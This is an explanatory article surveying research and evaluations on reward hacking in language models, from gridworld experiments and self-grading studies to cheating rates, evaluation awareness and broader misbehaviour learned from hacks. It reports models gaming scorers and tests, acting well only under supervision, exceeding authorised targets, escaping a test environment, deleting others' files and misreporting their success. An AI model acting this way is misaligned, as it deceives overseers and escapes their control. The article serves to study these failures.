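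In Boat Race, a boat should travel clockwise round a ring of eight squares, four of which have arrows. In the original game, the boat earns 3 points for entering an arrow square in the right direction and loses 1 point for every move. The hidden score measures progress round the ring.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 24.07 | 48.42 |
| GPT-5-mini | 9.43 | 12.66 |
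| GPT-4.1-mini | −18.98 | −14.00 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | −19.94 | −9.06 |

Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which writes out long reasoning before each move, completed laps. GPT-5-mini repeatedly stepped on and off a single arrow square. In one attempt, it wrote in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth, but continued. It earned less than half the visible reward that Qwen3-235B-Thinking did, so the loop looks like a bad habit even by the reward the model could observe.

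But looping is probably not why it lost those points. A lap takes eight moves and earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4. Stepping off an arrow and on again takes two moves and earns 3 − 2 = 1. Both earn half a point per move, or 25 points in a full game. GPT-5-mini more likely lost its points before it started looping, since in the attempt that Çağatan and Zhao trace in detail, it settled into the loop only after move 36. Under these rules, a boat that loops from the start makes no progress but loses almost no visible reward.

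The two models at the bottom of the table weren't exploiting anything, because their visible reward was far below zero. When Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96, which closed more than half the gap with the Thinking version. Confusion about the task must therefore explain much of the failure, although they conclude that it is not the main cause.

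In two other games, observed reward was much higher than true performance. In Absent Supervisor, a short path crosses a square that costs 30 points, but only when a supervisor is present, in about half the games. The hidden score deducts the 30 points every time. All four models took the short path whether or not the supervisor was there, and GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 in observed reward and 13.39 in hidden score. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes every tomato look watered, much as the delusion box would. GPT-5-mini got 13.26 in observed reward and 3.41 in hidden score. Qwen3-235B-Instruct got 5.01 on both, the highest hidden score of the four.

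These results don't show that reward drew the models to the short path or the bucket. Nobody had trained them on the games or told them the rules, and a person who didn't know about the penalty square would also walk straight across it. Good scores can also be accidental. In a game about accepting shutdown, Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored very well because it mistook the shutdown square for an item to collect and walked into it.

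### Training on the visible score

To test the effect of reward, Çağatan and Zhao trained four older models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Each model played four times from the same starting position, and training then strengthened the behaviour in the attempts that scored above the average of the four. Before training, all four models played badly and showed no comparable gap between the two scores, so any gap that appeared later came from the training.

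In Boat Race, models of every size learned to go back and forth on one arrow. The two largest reached about 22 in observed reward and about 0 in hidden score. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid finds the nearest reward at once, and the comparison within the group strengthens that behaviour. No attempt includes a full lap, so training can't strengthen lapping. This is a sound explanation of why the models never tried a lap, but a perfect series of laps would have earned only about 25 in observed reward, so even a model that stumbled on one would have gained little by switching to it.

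Absent Supervisor is more revealing. Suppose that, before any penalty, the short path to the goal earns 46 points and the detour earns 42, and that the supervisor is present half the time.

| Policy | Observed reward | Hidden score |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short path | 31 | 16 |
| Take the detour only when supervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the detour | 42 | 42 |

Two of the three runs with the 7-billion-parameter model ended at about 25 observed and 10 hidden, and the 14-billion-parameter model reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao treat these as the same failure at two sizes, but the smaller model's scores resemble the first row and the larger model's resemble the second. If so, the smaller model was stuck, because it kept incurring a 30-point penalty that a few extra moves would have avoided, while the larger model had found the highest-scoring policy, which is to behave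 well only under supervision.

The clearest case of a model stuck in a worse strategy comes from Island Navigation, a game where the observed reward and the true score are the same. The player has to reach a goal without stepping into the water. Models of up to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water, apparently because they mistook it for the goal. Each move loses a point and drowning ends the game, so drowning quickly scored better than wandering for a long time. Reaching the goal would have earned about 45 points. One run with the 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach it, but other runs at that size did not.

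Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies. Finer credit assignment, which compares single moves made from the same position instead of whole attempts, changed nothing in Absent Supervisor or Island Navigation. A prompt that told the model to consider unexplored areas made it explore more at first, but it still adopted the short path once it found it. This would be expected if the short path earns reward, because exploring more only changes when the model finds it. Showing the model its last ten moves instead of two didn't help either.

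A small bonus for randomness did not stop the unwanted behaviour, and a bonus ten times as large made the models produce incoherent text. This kind of bonus encourages models to vary each word they choose, but they have to follow an unusual plan for many moves to find a new route.

All these models are small or old by current standards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's September 2026 model scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar games. Mistaking water for a goal is therefore weak evidence about the strongest models. Behaving well only under supervision is more relevant to them, since a better player would find that policy sooner.

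### Models that set their own grade

In the gridworlds, the designer still controls the score, but Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, let the model control it. This matters in practice because some training methods already have models criticise or grade their own answers.

Africa and Ting first prove when controlling the reward channel beats doing the task. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that one action, available in every situation, always brings a reward of 1, and that honest work brings at most r on average, where r is below 1. An agent that always manipulates its reward gets

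1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

An agent that does honest work once and then whatever is best gets at most

r + γ/(1 − γ)

Manipulation is worth more than a step of honest work by at least 1 − r, where r is the reward for the honest step. This advantage holds for every discount factor γ unless honest work earns a perfect reward of 1. If honest work earns 0.2 and γ is 0.9, manipulation is worth 10, while a step of honest work is worth at most 9.2, including later rewards. The proof assumes that the manipulation works every time, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent had to be confident that the delusion box existed.

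The proof concerns the best policy, which a learner may never find, but a self-grading model should find this one easily. Raising its grade from 0.6 to 0.7 immediately increases its reward, and so does every further rise up to 1, so a learner that improves in small steps never has to accept a lower reward along the way.

The experiments gave two models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. An automatic measure called ROUGE scored the summaries by how much wording they shared with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but an external score alone determined its reward.

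The table shows grade inflation, which is the average grade minus the average true score.

| What set the reward | Summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own grade | 0.92 | 0.20 |
| An external score | 0.55 | Near zero or below |

When Llama graded its own summaries, its reward climbed close to 1, but the summaries' true score was about 0.05. When the reward was external and Llama did not grade itself, the true score was about 0.20.

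Separating the reward from the grade therefore reduced the inflation on summaries by 0.37, to 0.55. Africa and Ting call the remainder overconfidence. Part of it may come from the measure, because a good summary can get a low ROUGE score if its wording differs from the reference. A model that grades such a summary 0.7 is not necessarily overrating it.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while it inflated its grades, even though correct answers earned no reward in that condition. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat good work and high grades as two sources of reward that add up. A simpler explanation, which doesn't depend on rewarding correct answers, is that Mistral could already do arithmetic and nothing in the training made it stop.

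The models moved towards a grade of 1, the highest reward available, so nothing here suggests that any of them was stuck. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't determine its reward, for example to influence whether its developers release it.

### Hacks that spread and routes that don't

Programming tasks give models many chances to interfere with their own scores. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment in which a Qwen model could either solve coding problems or overwrite the function that tested its solutions. In every run, the model learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps, and it did so 79 per cent of the time in a later evaluation. This is wireheading in the strict sense, because the model changed the function that measured its work.

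Stronger models have done the same outside such experiments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the developer's safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview. The summary *Reward Hacking* lists two cases from it in which the model altered a scoring system to always return perfect scores. In another case, the model submitted a weaker answer in place of a nearly perfect one that would obviously have come from cheating. The model mentioned avoiding detection in its reasoning.

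Models find such tricks reliably, yet the gridworld models never found a lap, and rarity alone doesn't explain the difference. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* hid rewards for certain keywords in writing tasks, and training amplified even patterns that the model had hardly ever produced before, though rarer patterns took longer. When a rare behaviour earns more reward, training reinforces it each time it happens to occur. A lap in Boat Race earns about the same reward as the loop, so training would hardly reinforce an occasional lap.

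### How often current models cheat

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic that had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. All five sometimes cheated by searching the internet for published answers, attacking systems outside the task or probing the testing software. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) gives cheating rates from 7.8 per cent of tests for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. Most of the models did not admit to cheating when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026).

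Cheating of this kind raises models' pass rates. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 similar tasks and found that they passed 41.5 per cent of the time on average, but only 26.1 per cent without cheating. Telling the models not to cheat, listing the forbidden methods and warning that cheating meant automatic failure cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, though four models cheated more. Some of the remaining cheating may still have been a reasonable gamble, because a model that can't solve a task would fail anyway and loses nothing by cheating.

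Newer models do better on such tests. Gray Swan, an AI security company, published a comparison in December 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

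The table lists some of the company's results, including those in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), alongside figures from peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). The second test consists of honeypots, tasks that offer an obvious opportunity to cheat.

| Model | Gray Swan | Honeypots |
|---|---|---|
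| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 per cent | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 per cent | About 10 per cent |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 per cent | About 30 per cent |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9 per cent | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8 per cent | – |

The two Claude models cheat at the same rate on one test, but one cheats three times as often as the other on the second, so a rate from a single test is a poor guide to how often a model cheats in general. Some of the strongest models had the lowest rates, which complicates the argument in *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) that stronger optimisation will keep finding new flaws in any reward. Either the developers of these models have found ways to counteract this tendency, or the models have become better at recognising a test.

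Some evidence supports the second possibility. In one honeypot, peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. One sentence would hardly change a fixed habit this much, so Fable 5.2's cheating seems to depend on how it interprets the situation. The added line may also have hinted at what the tester wanted. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

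Anthropic's own tests also found this kind of effect. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), awareness of being tested shaped a choice Claude Mythos 5.2 made in 43 per cent of the company's audit transcripts. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

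In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation with difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that the two models came out less than two months apart, which left little time to correct such a serious fault, and that they may have had similar training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

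The same document tracks what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. Metagaming is evidence against the strongest version of Turner's claim that trained agents will not primarily seek reward, though a model may also think about the grader only to work out what the task requires.

A low cheating rate also doesn't guarantee honest reports. Fable 5.2's descriptions of some of its honeypot solutions gave different numbers from those in its code. peralice at first thought the grader had made errors in these cases. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

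Severe cases are less common in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2 per cent of them. One agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests.

In almost all of these cases, the exploit raises at least the score that the model can see. None of these evaluations describes a current frontier model trapped in a loop that scores lower than honest work would. But evaluators who look for cheating look for undeserved high scores. A model stuck in such a loop would get a low score, which they would probably attribute to lack of ability.

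### What learning to cheat teaches

Rewarding a hack makes a model more likely to repeat those particular actions. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* examines the greater worry, that a model trained on hacks that do little harm will also cheat in other situations, where the harm could be serious.

Researchers at Anthropic found that the effect can go well beyond cheating. They trained a model in coding environments that it learned to hack, and it then also cooperated with malicious users, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share its developers' aims. When the researchers used it as a programming agent, it attempted sabotage, including in the code for the study itself. None of this earned reward in training, so the search for a higher score can't explain it directly. InternetUA reports that another Anthropic study, from August 2026, also found that models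 that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously.

Standard safety training with prompts that resembled ordinary chats only partly repaired the damage. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Training on more varied prompts worked, and so did preventing the hacking in the first place. To prevent a hack, the developer has to recognise it, much as Metoyer had to know which action was the button before penalising it.

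A third remedy, *inoculation prompting*, is to tell the model during training that exploiting the flaw is acceptable. The model still learns to exploit it but does not develop the wider misbehaviour. Training rewards the same actions with or without this instruction, so the instruction must account for the difference. A likely explanation is that a model rewarded for breaking a rule becomes more inclined to break others, whereas a model rewarded for a permitted shortcut learns mainly the shortcut.
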